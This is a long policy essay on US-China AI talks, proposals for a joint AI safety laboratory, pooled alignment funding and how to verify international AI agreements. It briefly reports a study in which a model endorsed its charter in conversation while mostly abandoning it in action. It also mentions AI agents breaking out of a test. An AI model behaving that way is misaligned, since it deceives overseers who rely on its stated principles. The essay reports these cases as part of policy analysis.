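Under the restrictions, scientists can still write standards together or compare published tests. Building a shared computing cluster, one of the projects that Bucknall and colleagues consider, would be much harder. If Washington does not want Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, it is unlikely to let Chinese researchers use a cluster of those chips without strict controls on what they run.

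The restrictions seem likely to damage trust, but their effect on the government talks is less clear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions on AI. If Chan is right, controls that protect the lead could make Washington more willing to talk.

They may also give Beijing a reason to keep talking, though not necessarily about safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told a news agency in a report carried by NDTV that China needed to stop a spiral of further controls, and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. On this reading, China values the AI dialogue partly because it keeps a friendly president engaged.

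### China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Premier Li Qiang presented the idea in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day after the scientists' fourth dialogue ended there. China wants the organisation to coordinate rules and help poorer countries gain access to AI.

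This is a sensible offer to governments that feel left out. The network of national institutes has only ten members, and most leading developers are in two countries. The proposal also serves China's interests, since states that depend on Chinese models and training may prefer Chinese standards. Roytburg's article describes Beijing as using open-source AI to win over the rest of the world while it talks to Washington.

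The organisation is unlikely to bring American and Chinese scientists together, because an American government that voted against the UN Panel has little reason to join a body based in Shanghai. China could lead testing in one group of countries while the United States and its allies work in another, and each group might distrust the other's results. A common incident form or testing checklist would be especially useful in that case, because both groups could adopt it without joining the same organisation.

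### Whether the channel works, and where scientists fit

There is no public sign that the incident channel is operating. In September the two governments said they had agreed to establish it. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times described a weaker commitment, an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, with its scope and operation still unclear. Officials may have made progress in private. But even a working channel would be of limited help if the two sides disagreed about when to use it.

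The hardest case is an attack that nobody intended. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom AFP quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asks what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. An official could call and say an experiment had gone wrong, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same.

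Scientists could make such a call more believable by agreeing in advance on which records a laboratory should keep during a dangerous test, and which of them it could share after an accident without revealing how the model works. They could also run exercises with invented incidents to see whether both sides classify them the same way. The risks are low because this work deals with protocols.

But the passages on AI in the two September texts do not mention scientists. The talks are part of a trade mechanism that the Treasury leads on the American side. The US testing centre, CAISI, would be a natural participant in Bessent's exchange of practices, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also issued the new chip restrictions. Chinese experts might wonder whether the Department would use what they told American testers about their models to design the next round of controls.

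### Narrow cooperation or cover for competition

Optimists about cooperation expect the US-China rivalry to continue. Lim and Kok report that experts see room to cooperate on shared weaknesses, such as cybersecurity, and to agree on procedures for a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an emergency. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, which is a reason to start with something smaller.

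Sceptics see little substance behind the friendly language. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that the Shenzhen summit would not alter America's fundamental choice to compete with China, and he warned against excessive illusions. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, had reached a similar conclusion about the May summit as a whole. The timing of the chip restrictions and the lack of any written detail on guardrails support this view.

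The talks can still be useful, even though the sceptics are right about the rivalry. The United States shared its designs for nuclear locks during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, while both sides kept building weapons. Both governments would lose if one of them mistook a runaway AI agent for an attack, however fiercely they compete over chips. The sceptics have a stronger case against the dialogue's broader promises, because officials can exchange "best practices" for years without changing how anyone tests a model.

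Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that no longer need presidents to settle every dispute. That is a fair standard, and the AI dialogue does not meet it yet, because it depends on two leaders' personal relationship and on a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce fails, the AI talks could stop too, even if both sides still want them. The two governments could reduce that risk by asking technical institutes to write the incident form and compare tests under a separate agreement.

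## Proposals for a joint laboratory and pooled research money

Since 2023 researchers have proposed that governments set up a joint AI laboratory, often calling it a "CERN for AI" after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments have not built one, but they have backed smaller ventures. The main ones are a British-led fund that has awarded over £27 million in grants and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, to which Canada and Germany have promised up to C$300 million. A joint laboratory for safety research would cost little by the standards of the AI industry, but it would struggle to get access to the companies' models.

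### Four models for an international institution

In 2023, Ho and colleagues described four institutions that could manage advanced AI internationally. Governments could create them or give their work to existing bodies.

| Institution | What it would do | Bodies it resembles | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commission on Frontier AI** | Establish what experts agree on about AI's opportunities and risks | The IPCC | Political pressure, and little research to assess |
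| **Advanced AI Governance Organization** | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Persuading states to join, and keeping up with the technology |
| **Frontier AI Collaborative** | Buy or develop advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Spreading useful AI without spreading dangerous AI |
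| **AI Safety Project** | Conduct technical safety research on a large scale | CERN and ITER, an international fusion-energy project | Access to models, and taking researchers away from developers |

The Governance Organization would have to give states a reason to join. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse to import AI from countries the organization had not certified, much as they bar flights from countries without ICAO certification. The Collaborative could offer its models to states that agreed to regulate AI strictly. But someone might misuse these powerful general-purpose systems, and many poorer countries would still lack the infrastructure and training to benefit from them. The UN Panel now does much of the work that Ho and colleagues proposed for the Commission.

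### The AI Safety Project

The Safety Project would bring leading researchers and engineers together to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues wanted it to have a lot of computing power, a strong engineering staff and access to advanced models through agreements with their developers, but they gave no figures. They hoped that its international standing would attract scientists who would not otherwise work on safety.

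Much of the expertise is in companies and civil society, so the project would not need to be an intergovernmental body like CERN. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to lead it at first, with AI companies and civil-society groups, because other countries were less worried about the risks. Membership would widen later. It was reasonable in 2023 to expect American leadership, but the US government has since withdrawn its backing from the Report and voted against the UN Panel.

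They also suggested a way to make membership worth paying for. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, including states that refused to contribute, but only members would jointly own any commercially valuable inventions or be able to license them cheaply.

Ho and colleagues had two serious doubts about the project. One was that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how developers build the systems and can influence the work directly. Letting researchers hold posts in both places would reduce the problem, but they might then be studying their own employer's products.

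The other was access, because someone with enough access to a model could copy its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Even without the weights, an outsider could train an imitation on the model's answers or learn enough about its design to reproduce it. Companies would be reluctant to take that risk, and a leak could also spread dangerous technology. Ho and colleagues proposed limiting membership, dividing sensitive information among separate teams and reviewing research internally before publication.

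The access a project needs depends on its subject. Researchers can develop many tests by sending questions to a model through a software interface (API). Interpretability researchers need the model's weights and design, but Ho and colleagues thought they could often use older models, which are less sensitive.

The paper left open whether the Safety Project would be the best way to make progress. Several of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so these doubts came partly from employees of companies that would have to grant the access.

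### Three meanings of "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for at least three kinds of laboratory:

- **A frontier laboratory** would train models to compete with those of the leading companies.
- **A public-benefit laboratory** would build AI for needs that companies neglect, such as public services or languages with few speakers. It could do useful work with models some way behind the frontier.
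- **A safety laboratory** would study how to test, understand and control AI, including models that others had built.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) offers another classification, with five concepts, and suggests judging their value with a method that businesses use to analyse competition.

A single project can combine these aims. For example, Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) calls for public AI infrastructure and takes as its model the European aircraft consortium that caught up with Boeing. But a frontier laboratory's need to guard its models closely conflicts with a public-benefit laboratory's need to share them. A safety laboratory needs companies to trust it with their secrets, which they are less likely to do if it also competes with them.

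The idea of a joint laboratory is easy to endorse because its label is vague. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause in building bigger models, but only if every leading company joined in. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post on his interview, reports that he had also always hoped people would collaborate scientifically as AI approached human-level ability. These statements are welcome from someone who controls frontier models.

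Even supporters admit that the plans lack detail. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when he co-wrote the 2023 paper with Ho, considers this the biggest obstacle. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he gives the idea a low "policy readiness level" because nobody has shown in enough detail how it would be feasible and serve the interests of companies and states. Duncan Cass-Beggs and two colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, have begun some of this work with a design framework for a joint international laboratory, which PYMNTS summarises.

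*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea of a joint laboratory and urges people to push for an inspection agency like the IAEA instead. A safety laboratory could complement such an agency by developing methods its inspectors would need. The objection is stronger against a frontier laboratory, which would be another developer for the inspectors to watch.

### Who would belong to a frontier laboratory

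The most ambitious proposals are for training frontier models jointly. They differ mainly in who would belong and what would happen to AI companies.

| Proposal | Members | Effect on existing developers |
|---|---|---|
| **MAGIC** | States that agree to a worldwide ban on rival projects | They would have to stop frontier development |
| **US-led allied partnership** | The United States, its allies and companies | They would gradually join the partnership |
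| **European laboratory** | EU and nearby states, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada as partners | They would face a public competitor |
| **"Bridge power" partnership** | States other than the United States and China | They would face a multinational competitor |

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on such development by everyone else.

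If this worked, it would end the race between developers, which none of the other three proposals would do by itself. But the American and Chinese governments would have to shut down their own companies' most valuable projects and trust each other not to restart them in secret. Members would also have to prevent whoever ran MAGIC from abusing its monopoly.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a discouraging precedent. In it, the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international body control the development of nuclear technology. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, an advocacy proposal, considers the plan a better inspiration than CERN and says it nearly succeeded, but the Soviet Union opposed it and tested its own bomb three years later. MAGIC would be harder to negotiate in one respect, because private companies already own the technology.

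In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. It would begin with a pilot project, expand if that went well, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Finally, the partners would seek agreements with adversaries. The partners would train the largest models in a few heavily guarded facilities. The main reward for joining would be access to advanced chips.

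Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state. His argument depends on frontier training becoming too expensive for almost anyone else. He cites projections that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4 and require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. He accepts that the case for a joint project would be much weaker if cheaper methods caught up.

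The politics have also become less favourable since Belfield wrote. In 2026 the US government twice interfered with foreign access to new American models. Allies might still want to join an American project, but they would have good reason to ask for guaranteed access before paying. China would have reason to see the partnership as an attempt to win the race, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the end.

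European plans would avoid dependence on Washington, at least for the models. The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. Its *Building CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory ultimately controlled by its member countries, which would initially be states in the EU and the European Economic Area and trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Two independent expert boards would monitor the laboratory's goals and how it expanded and released its systems. Countries could join at different levels, so the laboratory could add members without giving all of them its most sensitive technology. A legal study that CFG commissioned found that the EU could set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, an existing form of public partnership under EU law.

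The European Commission has used the same name for a different initiative. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in February 2025 that she wanted to replicate CERN's success, and linked this to building very large data centres. A spokeswoman said that the initiative would normally be for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might therefore be excluded. Data centres can support research, but do not by themselves give scientists from different countries a common programme.

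### What middle powers want now

Calls for a frontier laboratory outside the United States and China have become more urgent during 2026. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, urged "bridge powers" to form a partnership before they became more dependent on those two countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can keep some choice over technology.

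In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that if frontier AI becomes indispensable and the United States becomes unreliable, a sensible country will conclude that it needs its own frontier AI, whatever the cost. He had doubted both premises and hoped that slightly weaker models or good relations with Washington would be enough, but by June 2026 he thought the evidence increasingly supported the worst case. He also warns that competing at the frontier is technically difficult and that middle powers are poorly organised for it.

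They would still depend on others for chips, since American companies design the best ones. But they have some leverage. Open Canada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World* points out that almost no company except the Dutch firm ASML can make the machines that print the most advanced chips. It recommends that Canada concentrate on a few things other countries need, including AI safety and independent testing, rather than try to build everything itself.

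Governments have shown interest in working together, but not yet in a joint laboratory. In autumn 2026, Norway and Finland led a joint statement by 20 countries and the EU calling for measures to control frontier models. Britain did not sign it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

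Canada and Germany have gone furthest in funding research together. In September 2026 they promised LawZero up to C$150 million and €100 million respectively, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). LawZero is a non-profit organisation trying to build an AI system that predicts and explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. The money will pay for staff, computers in Canada and an office in Germany. This makes LawZero the closest thing to a joint safety laboratory with serious public funding, although it has its own research programme and is not a shared facility for scientists with competing ideas.

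Commercial AI attracts larger sums. In November, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (Global News) reported that Canada would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI company that is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. That is more than ten times the maximum Canada has promised LawZero.

### How far the comparison with CERN holds

In the early 1950s no European country could afford to rival American or Soviet physics alone, so twelve of them pooled their money to found CERN. Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* stresses that they did this through a binding treaty, which allowed a modest laboratory to grow into the world's leading centre for particle physics. Under a similar treaty, researchers at an AI safety laboratory could plan for decades, and a new government could not cancel its contribution as easily as it can end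 a grant.

CERN could also be open in a way that a frontier AI laboratory could not. Its convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. These rules do its members little harm, because a measurement of the Higgs boson does not help anyone attack a power station or put a rival out of business. The weights of a frontier model could help with both. A government would hesitate to pay for such a model if every other member, or anyone who downloaded it, could use it freely.

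CERN also has the best equipment in its field, so physicists who want to study the highest-energy collisions have to go there. In AI, companies own the best equipment and the most advanced models. A new laboratory would start behind them and would have to keep replacing its chips, whereas a collider can remain useful for decades.

The older approach of shared research still suits some AI work, including CERN's own. In October 2026, CERN agreed with the French company Mistral to develop Flare, a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that CERN wants its capabilities to serve the whole physics community and that neither side has disclosed a budget. Sharing is relatively easy here because the model is for reconstructing collisions. Even so, Mistral gains access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets while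 it tries to compete in frontier science.

The comparison therefore best fits a safety laboratory that studies testing methods, monitoring and other subjects on which it can publish its results. It is weakest for a frontier laboratory, which would resemble a weapons programme or a technology company more than a physics centre. A public-benefit laboratory falls between the two, depending on how capable its models are.

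### The Alignment Project

The largest pooled fund is the AISI-led Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with over £15 million. That was more than the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave to technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

Another £12 million followed in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the overall total. The public partners include Australia's and Canada's safety institutes and two British research agencies. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic and investment funds also take part. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is listed as a backer.

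Demand far exceeded the money available. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in thirteen. The average grant was roughly £450,000. Researchers could also receive computing power, credits for commercial models and advice from the institute's scientists.

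The funded projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems, and whether designers should make some systems forget what they have learned about a user. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero received a grant as well. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, and AISI did not explain in its announcement how it had handled the overlap.

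AISI awarded the first grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) is a recent example of independent research in the same field. It examined a method in which developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave before they teach it specific tasks. They hope the model will absorb general principles and apply them in situations its later training does not cover.

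The researchers invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained one version on documents about a charter of rules and another on documents about maximising profit. They then showed both versions 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the version trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

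Next they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that favoured profit over the charter. The same model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a tester who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

The method also carried over only partly to rules that the later examples did not demonstrate, raising one model's compliance with those rules from 19% to 53%. Baines and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not show that the method can solve the hardest alignment problems. They tested it on an invented job, using models of up to 110 billion parameters, and acknowledge that their techniques may differ from those at frontier companies. They add that greater openness from the companies would help settle the question.

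The Alignment Project is popular, but its future is uncertain. In February the British government said a second round would open in the summer. By August, the AI Security Institute had written on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A team rejected from the pool of 800 applicants could not plan its work around such a promise. The project's dependence on companies is another weakness, because a developer can stop contributing if the research becomes inconvenient.

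### What a safety laboratory would cost

A rough budget for a safety laboratory needs to count only staff and chips. If the laboratory employs *R* researchers at an average yearly cost of *s* dollars each and rents *N* chips all year at *p* dollars an hour each, its yearly cost is *Rs* + 8,760*Np* dollars, since a year has 8,760 hours.

A joint laboratory with 300 researchers at $300,000 each and 10,000 chips running all year at $2.50 an hour would cost $309 million a year, with $90 million going to staff and $219 million to chips. Its research team would be about three times as large as that of AISI, which has recruited over 100 technical staff.

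The salary and the rental price are assumptions, and both could be too low. Doubling staff costs would raise the total to $399 million, and doubling the rental price would raise it to $528 million. Secure buildings and support staff would add more, but the laboratory might not need all its chips all year, which would reduce the cost. It would probably cost a few hundred million dollars a year, or somewhat more for a very secure site.

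The number of chips matters much more than either price. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that a European laboratory would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each with two AI processors, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Belfield projects a data centre with tens of millions of processors in 2030. The table applies the same rent to every processor for comparison, although newer chips would cost more per hour.

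| Purpose | AI processors | Yearly rent at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety research** | 10,000 | $219 million |
| **A competitive European laboratory (CFG)** | 400,000 | $8.8 billion |
| **A frontier training run in 2030 (Belfield)** | At least 10 million | At least $219 billion |

A few willing governments could therefore afford a safety laboratory. Governments already fund CERN, which spends about $1.2 billion a year according to the *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposal. The safety laboratory's annual budget of $309 million would be about a quarter of that. The roughly US$215 million that Canada and Germany promised to LawZero would cover this budget for about eight months, and the Alignment Project's entire funding of roughly $35 million would cover it for about six weeks.

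Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, about $83 million an hour, they would spend the laboratory's yearly budget in less than four hours. The comparison is loose, because capital spending pays for buildings and chips that last several years and serve many purposes besides AI research. Even so, it makes lack of money a poor excuse for not having a safety laboratory. It also suggests that governments cannot match the companies at the frontier without spending many times more than they have offered so far.

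### What the laboratory could not do without companies' models

With 10,000 chips, the laboratory could train its own models. If each chip performs about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the cluster would need about two months to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ calculations that Belfield gives for GPT-4. A cluster of that size would be enough for many experiments on how training affects behaviour. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the same cluster would need nearly 1,600 years for the training run projected for 2030.

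The researchers could also study open-weight models, develop better tests and work on mathematical theory. They could repeat the experiments of Baines and colleagues on a larger scale to make the results more convincing. Grants can support much of this work without a central laboratory, so scientists would not have to move. A common site would mainly help with experiments that need a large cluster or a permanent engineering team.

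Without access to companies' models, however, the laboratory could not find a dangerous ability in a closed model before its release. After release, it would have only a customer's access, so it could not examine the model's internal activity for signs of deception. It might develop an excellent method for doing so on an older model but be unable to test it on the systems that matter most.

A joint laboratory would also know little about how companies train and use models internally. If agents broke out of another test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the laboratory would need the developer's records to find out why. Spending billions of dollars a year to train its own frontier model would not solve this, because a company's model might fail in different ways.

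Chatham House has argued that a CERN-like body studying frontier safety would need privileged access to companies' models under agreed conditions. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot*, Bello (2026) suggests that Canada and the EU jointly demand access to companies' models, since the most capable ones often remain unreleased. The two would have more bargaining power together, especially if they made access a condition of public contracts.

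Governments would do well to negotiate access to unreleased models before they rent thousands of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic already support the Alignment Project, so the companies could start by letting some of its researchers examine these models on company premises. For a team studying how models behave after training, that could be more useful than a larger grant.

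## Research on how to verify an international agreement

Countries that agreed to limit AI development would need to verify one another's compliance without exposing more of their own work than necessary. Seismologists worked out how to do this for nuclear tests after governments on both sides of the Cold War gave them a common mandate in 1976. Researchers have proposed many ways to verify an agreement on AI, but several of the most promising do not work yet. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

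### The Group of Scientific Experts

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because nobody could reliably verify a ban on them. Monitors have to detect weak tremors and tell explosions from earthquakes, which shake the ground in much the same way.

Experts from both blocs had discussed the problem in Geneva in 1958. They considered a network of about 170 monitoring posts, which governments never built. One difficulty, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian seismologist who took part in the later work, was that the experts expected some earthquakes to look so much like explosions that inspectors would have to visit the site. The Soviet side estimated 20 such cases a year and the American side 100.

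After another expert meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, which first met eleven days later. Soviet experts missed that session but joined within about a year.

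According to North and Stead in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, the group worked by consensus, so every report, data format and test plan needed unanimous agreement. This slowed the work, but it also meant no government could later dismiss a procedure as a rival's invention.

### What governments gave and what they kept

The group's mandate lasted unusually long. The version governments approved in August 1979 still applied in 1991, so the scientists could plan trials years ahead. Governments also supplied data from stations they chose, and paid their own experts. By 1970, the United States had already spent about $450 million on a programme of research into the underlying seismic science, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of a Norwegian research institute.

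Governments limited what they shared by dividing the data into two levels. Level I was a short routine report on each signal, with its arrival time, strength and frequency. Level II was the full recording, which a country sent only on request and through a facility its government had authorised. In its *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament of the Ad Hoc Group* (1984), the group said the system would help states with their own verification. The scientists would not decide whether anyone had cheated. The eventual treaty also leaves that judgement to member states.

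No government had to reveal how its weapons worked, admit foreign inspectors to its test sites for the trials or stop testing while the scientists prepared. Some governments resisted sharing continuous recordings until the political changes of the early 1990s.

### Three worldwide trials

The group ran three large trials, mostly using signals from natural earthquakes.

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995–2000 |
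|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Two months | 42 days of data | Five years |
| **Countries** | 37 | 34 | 60 by mid-1996 |
| **Stations** | 75 | 60 | 133 by mid-1996 |
| **Main data** | Short reports | Short reports and full recordings | Continuous recordings from the primary stations |
| **Data centres** | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | The same three and Canberra | One, in Arlington, Virginia |

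In the first trial, countries sent their short reports over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications network. The group's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) acknowledges that the stations were very unevenly spread around the world. But they were sufficient for testing the procedures, which was the trial's purpose.

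The second trial exposed more serious problems. More than 100 people worked at national centres, yet about 20% of the signal reports arrived late and over half could not be matched to any event. The four international centres also disagreed. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four, according to the group's *Progress Report to the Conference on Disarmament on the Thirty-Second Session* (1991). After fifteen years, the group had not addressed how to tell explosions from earthquakes, although it called this crucial for monitoring a ban.

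The scientists therefore used a single centre in the third trial, and it catalogued 99,212 events in five years. Analysts rejected about half of the events that software proposed, and had to add roughly a tenth of the events in the final bulletins by hand. *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996), a paper by the group's scientific secretary, reported that the network detected events as well as theory predicted where it had enough stations. Recruiting countries took much longer than expected, and many needed money or technical help from another government.

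By August 1996, 32 of the 50 primary stations planned for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system were operating in the trial, according to the *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty a month later by 158 votes to 3. Negotiators were able to base much of its verification system on one scientists were already running.

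The treaty has not entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it and some have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. The monitoring system operates anyway and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Good verification removed a strong technical objection to a ban, but it could not make governments ratify the treaty or stop North Korea from testing.

### What parties to an AI agreement would check

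States could promise to test large models before release, to keep a dangerous model out of use, or not to train models above a certain size. The last promise is the hardest to verify, because inspectors would need confidence that no one had trained a forbidden model anywhere in the country.

The usual measure of an AI model's size is the number of calculations used to train it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10²⁶ had emerged as a common threshold for closer scrutiny. If *N* chips each perform *r* useful calculations a second for *t* seconds, the total is *Nrt*. At 400 trillion calculations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the threshold, and 100,000 chips about 29. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, how fast they are and how long they ran can work out the largest model the site could have trained.

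A developer could evade this check by splitting the work across several sites. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could together reach the threshold in about 29 days if their connections were good enough, although none could do so alone in that time. To catch this, inspectors would have to add up the chips across the whole country.

### Records kept by chips

Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is calculating. A late response gives the auditor a reason to ask for more information, but it does not prove cheating, since the chip might be faulty or serving customers.

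Random checks can be effective even if the auditor tests only a small share of the chips. If a developer secretly uses a fraction *f* of its chips and the auditor makes *k* independent checks, the chance of finding at least one secretly used chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*. When 1% of the chips are in secret use, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding one and 300 checks have a 95% chance. This assumes that every check works and that the auditor can reach all the chips.

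The second assumption is the weaker one, because a cheating state would keep its secret chips off the list. Belfield therefore wants a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity and records who holds it from the factory onwards. Tracking the chips is easier because few companies make them. He reports that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods under comparable export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A registry would still miss chips sold before it existed, unless their owners declared them.

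Chips could also save a fingerprint of the model at regular intervals during training. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the code. The developer would keep the full training record, and an inspector could rerun a short section of the training on trusted machines to see whether the result matched the record. Repeated runs can differ slightly because computers round numbers, so the two sides would have to agree on how close a match must be. They would also have to decide where to do the rerun, since it uses the developer's data and model.

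### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and compare the total with the registry and the operator's usage reports. They could also check the chips' security features for tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of six layers of verification, suggests checking the data centre's design, as IAEA inspectors do for nuclear facilities, which could help show that it has no hidden rooms full of chips. Between visits, security cameras could watch for anyone moving or tampering with chips.

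Inspectors can search only the places they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden or underwater data centre, or training spread across many small sites. It suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose such a project. Both sources have limits, since an employee who reports a secret military project takes a serious personal risk and smugglers falsify records.

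Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical methods for verification were not yet feasible, but that inspections could often replace them. If a chip cannot produce a trustworthy record, for example, an inspector may be able to examine it in person. Inspections make an early agreement possible, but until better tools reduce the need for them, governments would have to admit foreigners to some of their most sensitive buildings.

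### Testing a model without revealing it

A state may also want to confirm that its rival has tested a model as promised. The developer would not want to hand over the model's weights. The tester would not want to hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. In principle, they could run the test on a computer that keeps both secret:

1. The developer gives the tester a fingerprint of the weights, from which nobody can reconstruct the model.
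2. Both sides inspect the computer and the testing software, which contain no secrets.
3. The developer loads the encrypted model and the tester loads the encrypted questions. Only a protected part of the hardware, called a secure enclave, can decrypt them.
4. The computer runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score, together with the fingerprint of the model it tested.
5. After release, an inspector checks that the model in use has the same fingerprint.

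Each side would need to trust the hardware. Chinese officials could suspect a backdoor in American chips, while American officials might worry about what Chinese engineers could do with a machine they held. The last step would also need repeating, because a developer can retrain a model after the test.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. When three national institutes got different arithmetic scores from the same model in 2024, they found the cause by exchanging code and reading the model's answers. In a sealed test, they would have seen only the scores. The two sides could reduce this risk by rehearsing the test openly on a model that anyone can download.

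### Which methods are ready

None of these methods appears to have been tested in an international trial like the three that seismologists ran, and some still need more research than others.

| Method | What it could confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Site visits, design checks and cameras** | The number of chips at a declared site | Established at nuclear sites, but would need adapting to data centres |
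| **Chip registry** | Who holds each chip | Mainly needs cooperation from manufacturers and owners |
| **Puzzles for random chips** | Whether a chip is in use | A proposal, which needs secure hardware |
| **Rerunning part of a training run** | Whether the training record is genuine | Unproven for frontier models against a determined cheat |
| **Sealed tests** | Whether a particular model took an agreed test | The main components exist, but rival governments would need to trust the hardware |

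The simpler verification methods confirm less. Inspectors could count chips soon after governments agreed to let them in, but a count would not show what the chips are being used for. Most of the more informative methods need hardware that is secure against a hostile owner, and specialist teams would have to test that security by trying to break it.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

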